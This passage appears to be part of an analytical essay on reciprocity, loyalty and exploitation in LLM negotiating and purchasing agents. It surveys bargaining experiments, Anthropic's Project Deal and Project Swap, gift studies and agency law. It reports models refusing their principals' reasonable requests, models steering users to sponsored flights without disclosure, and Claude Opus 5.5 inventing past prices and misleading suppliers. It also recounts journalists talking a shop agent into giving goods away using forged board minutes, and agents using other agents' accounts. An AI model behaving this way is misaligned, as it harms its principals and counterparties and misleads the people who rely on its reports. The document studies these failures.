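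Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested these two abilities separately. They had copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, warranty and interior. Each agent had its own priorities. In some negotiations, the researchers also gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They scored each deal from 0, where an agent would do as well to walk away, to 1, the best deal it could possibly get:

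| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Failed negotiations out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. Even so, the seller gained nothing, which is striking because its prompt told it never to give away for free what the other side wanted. With another open model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

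The sellers' written reasoning usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly, and their offers moved towards those priorities. But these offers seldom gained the sellers anything on their own priorities. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers did not recover the loss through the price, which differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals in which the seller had given way on the model or interior and deals in which the buyer had.

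That comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring reciprocity, and it covers only the exchange of concessions within one deal. The sellers were accommodating, and the buyers did not reciprocate. The prompts may have contributed, since they stated that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. But buyers and sellers both received these instructions, so the instructions do not explain why the sellers gave up more.

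Opening offers also mattered in the 123 deals for a sedan, where the final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. Matched concessions would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler habit of staying near the first number mentioned.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to get the agents to trade concessions. Before every offer, each agent had to name something it would give up, something it wanted in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". The deals were no more efficient, meaning that there was as much room as before to improve one side's position without hurting the other. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 in 100. That rise may well be due to chance, because the condition with no information and no trading plan, which the researchers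 ran in both experiments, failed 13 times in one and 5 times in the other.

One exchange suggests why the plans did not help. The buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance on its old car. The seller then offered to include the accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Each proposal was sensible on its own, but the seller's cancelled what the buyer had just asked for. The template made each agent ask for something in return for its own concessions, but did not make it respond to the other side's. An agent might do better if it had to answer the other side's proposal with "yes", "no" or "yes, if" before making its own.

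### Trades between people, language models and calculating programs

Earlier models made concessions even when nobody had told them what the other side wanted. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program. They played in groups of three, and each player began with ten chips in each of two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for each of the other colours. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and either of the other two could accept.

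Suppose Ann values a blue chip at 20 cents and Ben values one at 90 cents. These are the results of three trades that Ann might offer:

| Ann gives | Ben gives | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 blue | 1 green | 30 cents | 40 cents |
| 2 blue | 1 green | 10 cents | $1.30 |
| 3 blue | 1 green | −10 cents | $2.20 |

People usually offered about one chip for one, as in the first trade. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and some of their offers would have lost them money. The purpose-built program, a Bayesian agent, began with every possible set of values for its opponents and discarded those that did not fit the offers they accepted and refused. It then made the offer with the highest expected gain. It tended to ask for more chips than it offered, and the other players often turned it down.

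Groups of Bayesian agents did best, achieving between 74 and 80 per cent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent and people 59. These figures are totals for the whole group, and a generous trade only moves money from one member to another. GPT-4o's generosity therefore cost its group little, because other copies of GPT-4o received the money. A furniture maker whose agent traded like that with a tough supplier would lose the money the agent gave away. The researchers did not test such a match, since each kind of player traded only with its own kind.

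The models' generosity also hurt them later, because they often gave up chips early and then lacked the ones they needed for a better trade. People missed many good trades as well.

Trading one chip for one is a fairness norm that players can apply, like splitting the difference, without knowing what anything is worth to the other side. Its use does not show that people were returning favours. The rules left little room for that, because each offer went to both other players at once, and chance decided who got the trade if both accepted. Qian and colleagues see no reason to think that their Bayesian agents' behaviour would carry over to repeated dealings that depend on trust and reciprocity. The two language models date from 2024, and newer ones may not be as generous. In the Osaka bargaining experiment, for example, GPT-5.4 nearly always opened by offering less than half.

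### Turning down a low offer

The ultimatum game, unlike the evidence so far, shows what a model does when somebody treats it unfairly. Refusing a low offer is negative reciprocity, and the player who refuses gives up their own share to do it.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models how they would divide sums from $10 to $10,000, and separately what smallest share they would accept. They told the model either that it was playing for itself or that it was advising a person, and that the opponent was either a person or another AI. The first two columns of figures are percentages of the sum, and the last two are estimated changes in percentage points:

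| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept | Change in offer if the opponent is a person | Change in smallest share if the opponent is a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | −23.6 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 | +27.2 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | −1.8 | −14.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
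| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | +12.9 | +12.8 |

People offer a little over 40 per cent of the sum on average and are very likely to refuse offers below 30 per cent. Only Mistral and the smaller Llama were as ready as people to punish a low offer. GPT-5 Mini would have accepted almost any offer. It was also among the models that almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, so it seems to lack both kinds of reciprocity. DeepSeek, Gemma and the smaller Llama would accept a smaller share of a larger sum, as Rabin expected people to.

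These figures come from thresholds the models stated without facing an actual offer. GPT-5.4 did turn down real offers in Osaka, but a refusal there did not end the game.

DeepSeek and the smaller Llama demanded more from people than from machines, Gemma and the larger Llama demanded less from people, and the other two models hardly distinguished between them. We might expect a model that cared about intentions as people do to demand more from a person, because a person can choose to be unfair. Since the models differ, a supplier can't assume that a purchasing agent will treat its sales manager and its software alike, or guess which would get better terms.

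For a principal, it matters more whether the model treats somebody else's money differently from its own. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself but recommended offering about 20 per cent when it advised a person. DeepSeek, GPT-5 Mini and the smaller Llama also recommended smaller offers than they made for themselves, while Gemma and Mistral made no clear distinction. The most generous figures in this kind of experiment may therefore overstate what a model would give away on a firm's behalf.

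Offering too little can also prevent a deal. DeepSeek advised people to offer another AI 10 per cent, whatever the sum, but when it was the AI receiving an offer from a person, it would on average have refused that share. If the furniture maker and the supplier both acted this way, they would be unlikely to reach an agreement.

Many of the models' explanations for offering more than half gave avoiding refusal as the main reason. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving the other side $9 to make acceptance as likely as possible. This behaviour is strategic, but it overestimates the risk of negative reciprocity from the other side and gives up more money than reducing that risk could be worth. Some explanations appealed to tit-for-tat, although the game had only one round. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has made them too accommodating,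 but they did not compare models before and after that training. They also warn that the explanations may not show what produced an offer.

### Project Deal

These experiments used imaginary goods, but in *Project Deal*, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude agents trade their real belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled in the company's messaging system, and closed deals without consulting anyone.

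Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants met afterward to hand over the goods.

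Because the same people brought the same belongings to all four markets, Anthropic could compare what different models got for the same item. An Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent did, and bought one for $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. Opus sold a folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

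Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. If the agents had always met halfway and the buyers' bids had stayed the same, the higher asking prices would have added $13. Opening high therefore seems to have helped less than it would under simple concession matching, though the aggressive sellers may have had better things to sell. With only 69 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the instructions.

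People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Before they learned which model they had been given, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

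The owner of the furniture company would probably also have trouble noticing that her agent paid 5p too much for each hinge, or gave up a £300 discount to return a £200 favour. For her to find out, the agent has to record what it conceded and why, and somebody has to compare the prices it paid with those of other suppliers.

The price gap between Opus and Haiku measures bargaining skill. It doesn't measure whether either model returns favours, and some goodwill may even look like failure. One participant told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. If his agent sold something cheaply, it would appear in the figures as a poor sale, but he may have got what he asked for. His colleagues might return the favour at work after the market had closed.

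Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and a colleague's agent accepted. This was an ordinary gift, and the two people and the dog later met. Researchers studying reciprocity would want to know what the recipient did for the dog's owner afterwards.

### Project Swap, and the time a favour needs

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. The agent's order of preference agreed with its person's for 61 per cent of the pairs of books, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

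Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. It also re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

This study is also about bargaining and how well agents know their principals, but it bears on reciprocity in one respect. To return a favour in proportion, an agent has to know what the favour was worth to its principal. The value of the £200 late fee is obvious, but a supplier that delivers two days early may have saved the furniture maker a contract or just filled its storeroom, and an agent that has only talked briefly with the owner won't know which.

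Reciprocity also needs enough time for the same people to trade again. The 69 people in *Project Deal* could form 2,346 pairs. If the 186 deals had been spread randomly over those pairs, only about seven would have been repeat trades between the same two people. A pair that had just made a deal would have had at most an 8 per cent chance of making another, far below the 50 per cent needed for cooperation even under grim trigger. A favour to a stranger in a one-week market will usually go unrepaid, however willing the agents are to reciprocate.

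A furniture maker and its hinge supplier meet far more often than that. To study such relationships, an experimenter could run a market for several months with agents that keep records of past dealings. Using Anthropic's method of running parallel copies, the experimenter could have a seller waive a delivery charge early on in one copy and collect it in another, then compare how the buyer's agent responded when that seller later asked for more time.

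## Loyalty to the principal and fairness to third parties

A purchasing agent that buys from the same firms for months will eventually have to choose between a firm that once did it a favour and an unfamiliar firm with a better offer.

### Who owns the favour?

The furniture maker needs drawer runners. Last year supplier A spent an afternoon helping the purchasing agent, for free, to convert an old parts list into a format that suppliers' ordering systems could read. A now bids £1,050 for the runners. Supplier B, which has never dealt with the furniture maker, bids £1,000 for runners of the same quality.

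If the agent returns the favour by choosing A, the furniture maker pays £50 more than it needed to, and B loses a contract it would otherwise have won.

Although A dealt with the agent, its help benefited the furniture maker, which would otherwise have had to pay someone to convert its parts list. So if anyone owes A something, the owner does. The agent should tell her about the help and let her decide whether and how to repay it. If A had instead given free computing time to the company that runs the agent, the furniture maker would have received nothing, and by choosing A the agent would be using the owner's money to repay a favour done for that company.

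Even if the owner feels indebted to A, giving it the contract is a poor way to repay it. She could instead send A £50 for its trouble and buy the runners from B, which would cost her the same £1,050 and let B keep the contract.

### When the help is evidence of better service

The agent has a better reason to pay more if A's help is evidence of how A will handle this order. The extra amount worth paying depends on the strength of that evidence and the cost of a bad delivery.

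Suppose that half of all suppliers are careful and botch 4 per cent of their orders, while the other half are careless and botch 24 per cent. The agent knows nothing about B, so it should expect B to botch the order with a probability of 14 per cent. Suppose also that careful suppliers give free help 60 per cent of the time when a customer is stuck, and careless ones 20 per cent of the time. Having helped, A is a careful supplier with probability

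(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75,

and its chance of botching the order is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24 = 9 per cent. That is 5 points lower than B's. If a botched order would cost the furniture maker £400, those 5 points are worth £20, and the agent should still buy from B. Paying £50 more makes sense only if a botched order would cost at least £50 / 0.05 = £1,000. It might cost that much if the runners were for the café and the furniture maker had agreed to pay a penalty for finishing late.

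The agent should also look for evidence about B. A few good references could easily outweigh one afternoon's help.

An owner who wants to know whether her agent is weighing evidence or returning a favour can ask what premium it would have paid if A had given the same help to a different customer. That help would be almost as good evidence of A's service, so an agent weighing evidence would pay nearly the same premium, while one returning a favour would pay none.

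### Small gifts and other people's money

People who buy on someone else's behalf will return favours at that person's expense that they would not return at their own. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) showed this in an experiment with students in Munich. Each group had two producers, a client and a decision maker. The decision maker received a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round to choose the product that was better for the client. The products were lotteries. For example, one might pay the client 5 or 11 with equal chances, and the other 3 or 17. The producer whose product the decision maker chose earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing.

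Before each choice, one of the producers received an extra token and could keep it or give it to the decision maker, for whom it became two tokens. The design removed the usual selfish reasons for returning a gift. The producers decided before they saw the products, so a gift could not be a sign of quality. The groups changed after every round, and the producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked. The table gives the percentage of decision makers who chose the product of the producer with the extra token:

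| That producer's product, by average payout | No gifts possible | Gift given | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 91.7 | 92.8 | 55.6 |
| Equal | 41.7 | 85.3 | 26.2 |
| 2 points worse | Under 10 | 47.1 | Almost none |
| 6 points worse | Under 10 | 48.6 | Almost none |
| All rounds | 34.2 | 67.9 | 21.2 |

A product 6 points worse was worse for any client, whatever the client's attitude to risk. Nearly half of the decision makers still bought it after a gift of two tokens. They also punished producers who kept the token, even when those producers had the better product.

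The 2012 version had 356 participants, and the final version, *You Owe Me* (2017), had 740, according to the American Economic Association's 2017 summary. In the main comparison, giving the gift raised a producer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points in the 2012 version and 29 in the final one. Withholding it lowered the chance by 13 points in the 2012 version and 15 in the final one.

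In another version of the game, the decision makers bought for themselves, and fewer than 5 per cent chose a giver's product that was 6 points worse. The contrast with buying for someone else is less certain in the larger sample, where Malmendier and Schmidt report that the gift's average effect was 10 points smaller when people spent their own money, a difference that could be due to chance. For products that were 6 points worse, the effect was 34 points smaller, with a p-value of 0.08.

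Almost all the decision makers strongly agreed that the producers gave gifts to influence them, and most admitted that the gifts had worked. They estimated that they had chosen what the client wanted 64.0 per cent of the time, and the true figure was 63.9 per cent. This does not fit easily with theories in which people repay kind intentions, such as Rabin's, because the recipients did not think the givers were being kind.

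Malmendier and Schmidt suggest instead that a gift creates a bond, which makes the recipient care more about the giver. Suppose the decision maker gives every other person's payoff a weight of α, and that a gift multiplies the giver's weight by k. Choosing the giver's product gives 16 tokens to the giver instead of the rival, and costs the client d. The decision maker favours the giver if

16kα > 16α + αd, which means k > 1 + d/16.

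If the decision maker bears the cost, d has its full weight, and the condition becomes

16kα > 16α + d, which means k > 1 + d/(16α).

With d = 6 and α = 0.25, the gift has to make the giver count 1.4 times as much as before when the client pays, and 2.5 times as much when the decision maker pays. A purchasing agent never spends its own money, so if a model in that role formed anything like these bonds, it would always be in the situation where gifts work best.

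The usual remedies did little in the 2012 version. Almost nothing changed when clients learned who had given a gift and what the decision maker had chosen. When gifts were three times as large, decision makers chose the giver's product 50 per cent of the time instead of 68, perhaps because they expected the larger gifts. This counts against rules that ban only large gifts. Letting clients share their profits with the decision maker reduced the effect, but they shared only 30 per cent of the time. When a client could have shared and didn't, almost 70 per cent of decision makers who had received a gift chose the giver's product even if it was 6 points worse.

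### The duty of loyalty

The law imposes duties on human agents rather than relying on them to resist such gifts. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that negotiate on someone's behalf, takes five duties from the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of agency law: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that loyalty includes passing on to the principal all the benefits of the agent's actions.

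A secret commission is a payment that an agent takes from the other side without the principal's informed consent. It breaches the duty of loyalty because the agent keeps a benefit from the principal's business. It also gives the agent a reason to favour the payer, and a seller that can afford to pay the buyer's agent could probably have lowered its price. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), the agent for the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel had taken €10 million from the seller without properly telling the buyers. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the buyers. Under a rule like this, the principal does not have to prove that the payment changed the agent's advice, which is often impossible to do.

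Principals can agree to a commission if they know about it. This disclosure is stronger than the kind that failed in Munich, where the clients could see what had happened but could not change it. If an owner hears of A's help before her agent places the order, she can still tell the agent to buy from B.

An LLM agent can't keep a commission for itself, so the money would go to whoever runs it. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a platform whose shopping agent has hidden instructions to prefer certain sellers even when a lower price is available. Such an agent would be working partly for the platform. The user would have no way of knowing, since platforms don't normally show users these instructions.

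Tests of loyalty can miss a returned favour. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* counts an agent as disloyal if it accepts terms worse than its principal's limit. If the owner had set a limit of £1,100, an agent that bought from A for £1,050 would pass, even though it had given away £50. The loss would appear only in a separate measure of how far the deal beat the limit. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as keeping the principal's information private and not letting the other side's messages sway a decision against the evidence. By that definition, the agent should treat A's reminder of past help only as evidence about A's service.

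### Do LLM agents return gifts?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a supplier gives an LLM agent a gift and the agent then chooses between that supplier and a better one. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) evaluates corruption among agents that govern together, a broader subject. Other research covers agents whose operators have a deal with a seller, and agents under pressure from the other side.

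*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between what a user wants and what a sponsor has paid for. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats the first paper's tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. Each model was told in its instructions that it worked for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. When the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name, the open models brought up the sponsored one 42 per cent of the time, and in 72 per cent of those cases they did not clearly say that it was sponsored.

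These models were following a hint from the operator, and no airline had done them a favour. The results show that a model may put a seller ahead of a user, but not whether it would do so out of gratitude. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the flights, the open models' rate fell from 47 per cent to 1 per cent. The owner of the furniture company could also ask for a table of bids before any recommendation, though a difference of £50 in £1,000 would stand out less than a fare twice as high.

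The operator might never notice the problem from its sales figures. As *TourMart* (2026) points out, a message that steers a traveller to an unsuitable, high-commission trip produces the same booking as one that finds the traveller a better trip.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models as agents whose counterparties probed, flattered and hurried them. Li works for a company that sells such agents. Nine models failed their principals in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing their principals' reasonable requests. Li and Shi also tried to make models more loyal by adding written rules or by further training. Models tended to refuse more when they leaked less, and neither method reduced both problems at once. An agent with strict orders to distrust favours might similarly refuse free help that its owner would have welcomed.

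The Munich results may not carry over to models. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and LLM agents chose among nine levels of risk and reward, first alone and then with a partner. People adjusted to their partners reciprocally. The agents also moved towards their partners, but their reciprocity was about a ninth as strong as people's and was not distinguishable from zero. But nearly all the models in Affonso's repeated games cooperated more after their partner had cooperated. Neither experiment involved a gift or a principal who would have to pay for returning it.

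The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give a purchasing agent the bids from A and B, along with a record of its past dealings with A, and change only that record:

| What the record shows | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| A and the agent exchanged routine messages | The effect of a familiar name |
| A helped the agent with the owner's parts list | The effect of a favour to the principal |
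| A gave the same help to another customer | The effect of evidence about A's service |
| A gave free computing time to the agent's operator | The effect of a favour that did not benefit the principal |
| A could easily have helped but declined | The effect of withholding a favour |

The routine messages matter because models respond to small changes in wording, and an agent might favour A merely because it had seen A's name more often. The researchers should also swap the order of the bids and tell the agent that an independent inspector had rated the two firms' service as equal. They could gradually lower B's price to find out how much of the owner's money the agent would spend to return the favour. One version could announce that the furniture maker was closing, to check whether the agent still favoured A when it had nothing to gain by doing so. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent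 in the share of agents choosing A would take about 200 runs of each version.

### Favouring one's own kind

A model may also favour a supplier that has never done anything for it, because a language model wrote the supplier's product description. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write a second description of each. Five models then chose which item to recommend. On average, they preferred GPT-4's product descriptions 89 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. The gap was smaller for papers (78 per cent against 61) and films (70 against 58).

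The comparison with people is weak because it rests on 13 research assistants, with only six for each kind of item. Those six may not have been typical shoppers. But if the models had preferred some text simply because it was better written, people should have preferred the same text, and for products they clearly did not.

The models do not seem to have favoured their own text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same choices, comparing how often each model chose its own text with the rate expected from the text's popularity and how often that model chose model-written text in general. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the data make a difference much above 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the calculation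 uses public data that anyone can check.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer research on models that grade answers is mixed. Żatuchin cites Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other answer. Several other studies he cites found that models rated answers from their own developer's models 3 to 12 points too generously.

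Favouritism towards one's own kind differs from reciprocity because it doesn't depend on what somebody has done. The sellers in Laurito and colleagues' experiment had no history with the models that chose between them, so there was nothing to reciprocate. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites other work in which agents favoured members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary.

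The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, though. Suppose A uses a language model to write its bids and answer offers, while the owner of B writes her own. The purchasing agent keeps choosing A because it prefers A's prose, and A's agent keeps accepting the purchasing agent's offers for the same reason. After a year, the records would look as if the two firms had been steadily doing each other favours.

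An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by having A begin to deliver late. A reciprocating agent would buy less from A, while an agent that only liked A's prose would keep buying. The experimenter could also have a model rewrite B's bids. An agent that liked model-written text would favour B at once, although B had done nothing for it.

The remedy for favouritism is also different. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people would have to pay for a good language model to be considered fairly. The furniture maker can avoid imposing one by asking suppliers to fill in a form with the price, delivery date and guarantee, and having its agent compare only those.

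### When returning a favour is fair to outsiders

The owner may decide to give A the contract after all, knowing about the extra £50. She would not be wronging B, because the money and the choice are hers and B had no right to her custom. B would lose a sale, as every unsuccessful bidder does.

She would wrong B if she had invited it to bid on the understanding that the lowest price for the required quality would win. B would have spent time on a bid that could not succeed, perhaps only so that she could show she had compared prices. She can avoid this by announcing her policy in advance. If she says that suppliers who have helped her get a 5 per cent preference, A's bid of £1,050 counts as £1,000, and B knows it must bid less than that to win and can decide whether to bid. Announcing the preference makes it fairer to B, but the Munich experiment suggests that openness does not make the person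 choosing less biased, so the owner should set the limit on it herself rather than leave that to whoever places the order.

Returning a favour is fair to outsiders when the person returning it is free to choose, any extra burden falls on those who take part, and everyone affected can know about the practice. These conditions rule out two sellers rewarding each other for keeping prices high, because their customers would bear the burden.

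Fairness to third parties rules out most favours in decisions where people have a claim to equal treatment. Suppose a furniture maker's agent sorts job applications and gives someone an interview because that person's agent once sent it useful information. Another applicant loses the interview for a reason unrelated to the work, and has no way of finding out.

If a clinic's booking agent rewards a helpful patient by moving them from tenth place to first, nine others each wait one appointment longer. A teacher's agent has no discretion to add marks for a student who was helpful in class, because employers and universities rely on a grade meaning the same thing for every student. An agent that handles a city's housing applications has even stronger reason not to return favours, because the homes do not belong to the city officials and the applicants cannot go elsewhere.

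Some cases involving queues are less clear. The café waited patiently when its cupboards were late, and the supplier's owner may want to put its next order ahead of other customers' orders. If she has promised the others a delivery date and can still meet it, moving the café up takes away nothing they were entitled to. If she has told everyone that she works through orders as they arrive, she should thank the café with a discount instead.

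### What strict impartiality would cost

An agent that always took the best bid and ignored past favours would be completely fair to B, but its owner might end up worse off. No contract obliged A to help with the parts list. Suppose the afternoon cost A £20 and saved the furniture maker £60. If A learns that helping never affects who gets the order, it has little reason to help again, and the two firms lose a joint gain of £40 each time such a problem comes up. If A would help four times a year in return for winning one order at a £50 premium, the owner would save £240 and pay £50 extra.

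Malmendier and Schmidt, whose experiment is the best evidence that gifts can do harm, also review research in which gifts increased cooperation. In one field experiment, a charity received 17 per cent more donations when its letters included a small gift and 75 per cent more when they included a large one. Paying A for each favour would preserve some of this value without affecting B, but many kindnesses are too small or unpredictable to price, and a supplier that expects an invoice after every phone call may stop calling.

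This is a good argument for letting an agent favour helpful suppliers, within a limit that the owner sets and tells the suppliers about. It does not apply to the furniture maker's last order, though, and the practice puts newcomers at a disadvantage. B cannot build up goodwill until somebody gives it a first order, and an owner who always rewards established suppliers may never discover that B would have been just as helpful. She could open a few orders a year to all bidders and award them on price and quality alone.

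The argument is much weaker for the clinic. Its booking agent and a regular patient might also come to work well together, with fewer missed appointments and quicker answers. But if the agent rewarded that patient with an earlier place in the queue, the other patients would wait longer, and most of them would get nothing from the relationship.

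## How reciprocating agents can be exploited

Once suppliers know that a purchasing agent rewards help, some will look for ways to get the reward without helping much. A few will find this easy, because some agents give things away whatever the other side does.

### Agents that give without conditions

A reciprocator is much harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always cooperates gets 0 points a round against a partner that always defects, while the partner gets 5. Against the same partner, tit-for-tat gets 0 only in the first round and 1 point a round after that.

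Anthropic had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office, then moved the experiment to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part, and twice they talked the agent into cutting all its prices to zero. They first appealed to its "communist roots", and later showed it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

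The journalists had done nothing for the shop, so an agent that did favours only in return for others would have kept its prices up. Unlike most customers, they were also trying to break it.

In the office shop, Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to approve or refuse financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused more than 100. A supervisor that customers can also win over adds less protection than a fixed limit in the payment software, such as a block on any sale below cost, because the agent can't lift that limit even if forged board minutes deceive it.

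### Betrayal on the last order, or the largest

A partner that knows an agent plays tit-for-tat can predict each of its moves. In a ten-round game, the partner can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. It then finishes with 32 points and the agent with 27, whereas both would have scored 30 if they had cooperated throughout. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether in round ten, so it would do this to a partner that kept cooperating.

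Three points is a small loss after nine good rounds, but the loss can be much larger in business, where some orders are worth far more than others. Let one round be worth k times as much as the rest, and let the agent play grim trigger. By defecting in that round, the partner gains (5 − 3) × k = 2k points. It then loses 3 − 1 = 2 points in every later round, and if the chance of another round is always p, it can expect p / (1 − p) of them. Cooperation therefore holds only if

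k ≤ p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.9, the limit is 9, so if the furniture maker usually pays £500 in advance, the prospect of future orders would protect an advance payment of £4,500 but not one of £6,000. A swindler could deliver a dozen small orders perfectly and then ask for a large deposit. Those deliveries are evidence only of how the supplier behaves when there is little to steal.

The agent can respond by risking less at a time. It can pay for a large order in instalments or on delivery, and it need not volunteer which order will be the last.

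### Fresh identities

Retaliation and reputation work only if the agent recognises its partner. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move with any new partner, so a supplier can exploit it repeatedly by opening an account under a new name after every bad delivery. The supplier earns 5 points a round instead of the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation, so it gains as long as each name change reduces its score by less than 2 points.

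Agents can easily get new names, since one person can run many of them and give each its own account. The agent using an account may also not be the one that built its history. Anderson reports that in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

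Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a remedy in which newcomers pay their dues by accepting worse treatment at first. Let the dues be d points. An honest player pays them once, while a cheat that changes its name after every round pays them every time:

honest player: 3 / (1 − p) − d

cheat: (5 − d) / (1 − p)

Honesty does at least as well when d ≥ 2 / p, or about 2.2 points when p is 0.9.

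Distrusting newcomers also penalises honest ones. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no other arrangement supports much more cooperation when new names are easy to get. The furniture maker can get round this by making new names harder to get. If it checks each supplier's company registration and bank details, an honest firm can provide them in a few minutes, but a cheat would need a new company for every fraud. A refundable deposit works similarly, because only honest firms get it back.

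### Small favours and invented ones

A supplier can also do the agent a favour in order to get a larger one back. If it gives the agent something that costs £10 and later asks for a £300 concession, it breaks even if one attempt in 30 succeeds. Some favours cost the supplier nothing, such as waiving a £50 handling fee that it added to the quote for that purpose.

People who buy for others can be exploited through small gifts, as the Munich experiment showed. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues found that appealing to a past favour can make a language model more likely to comply with a request.

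A counterparty can also exploit an agent that keeps no memory between orders by reminding it of a favour that never happened. Language models already invent histories when they are the buyers. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, found that Claude Opus 5.5 made up past prices and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. A purchasing agent should therefore rely on its principal's records and treat a favour that appears only in the supplier's email as unproven.

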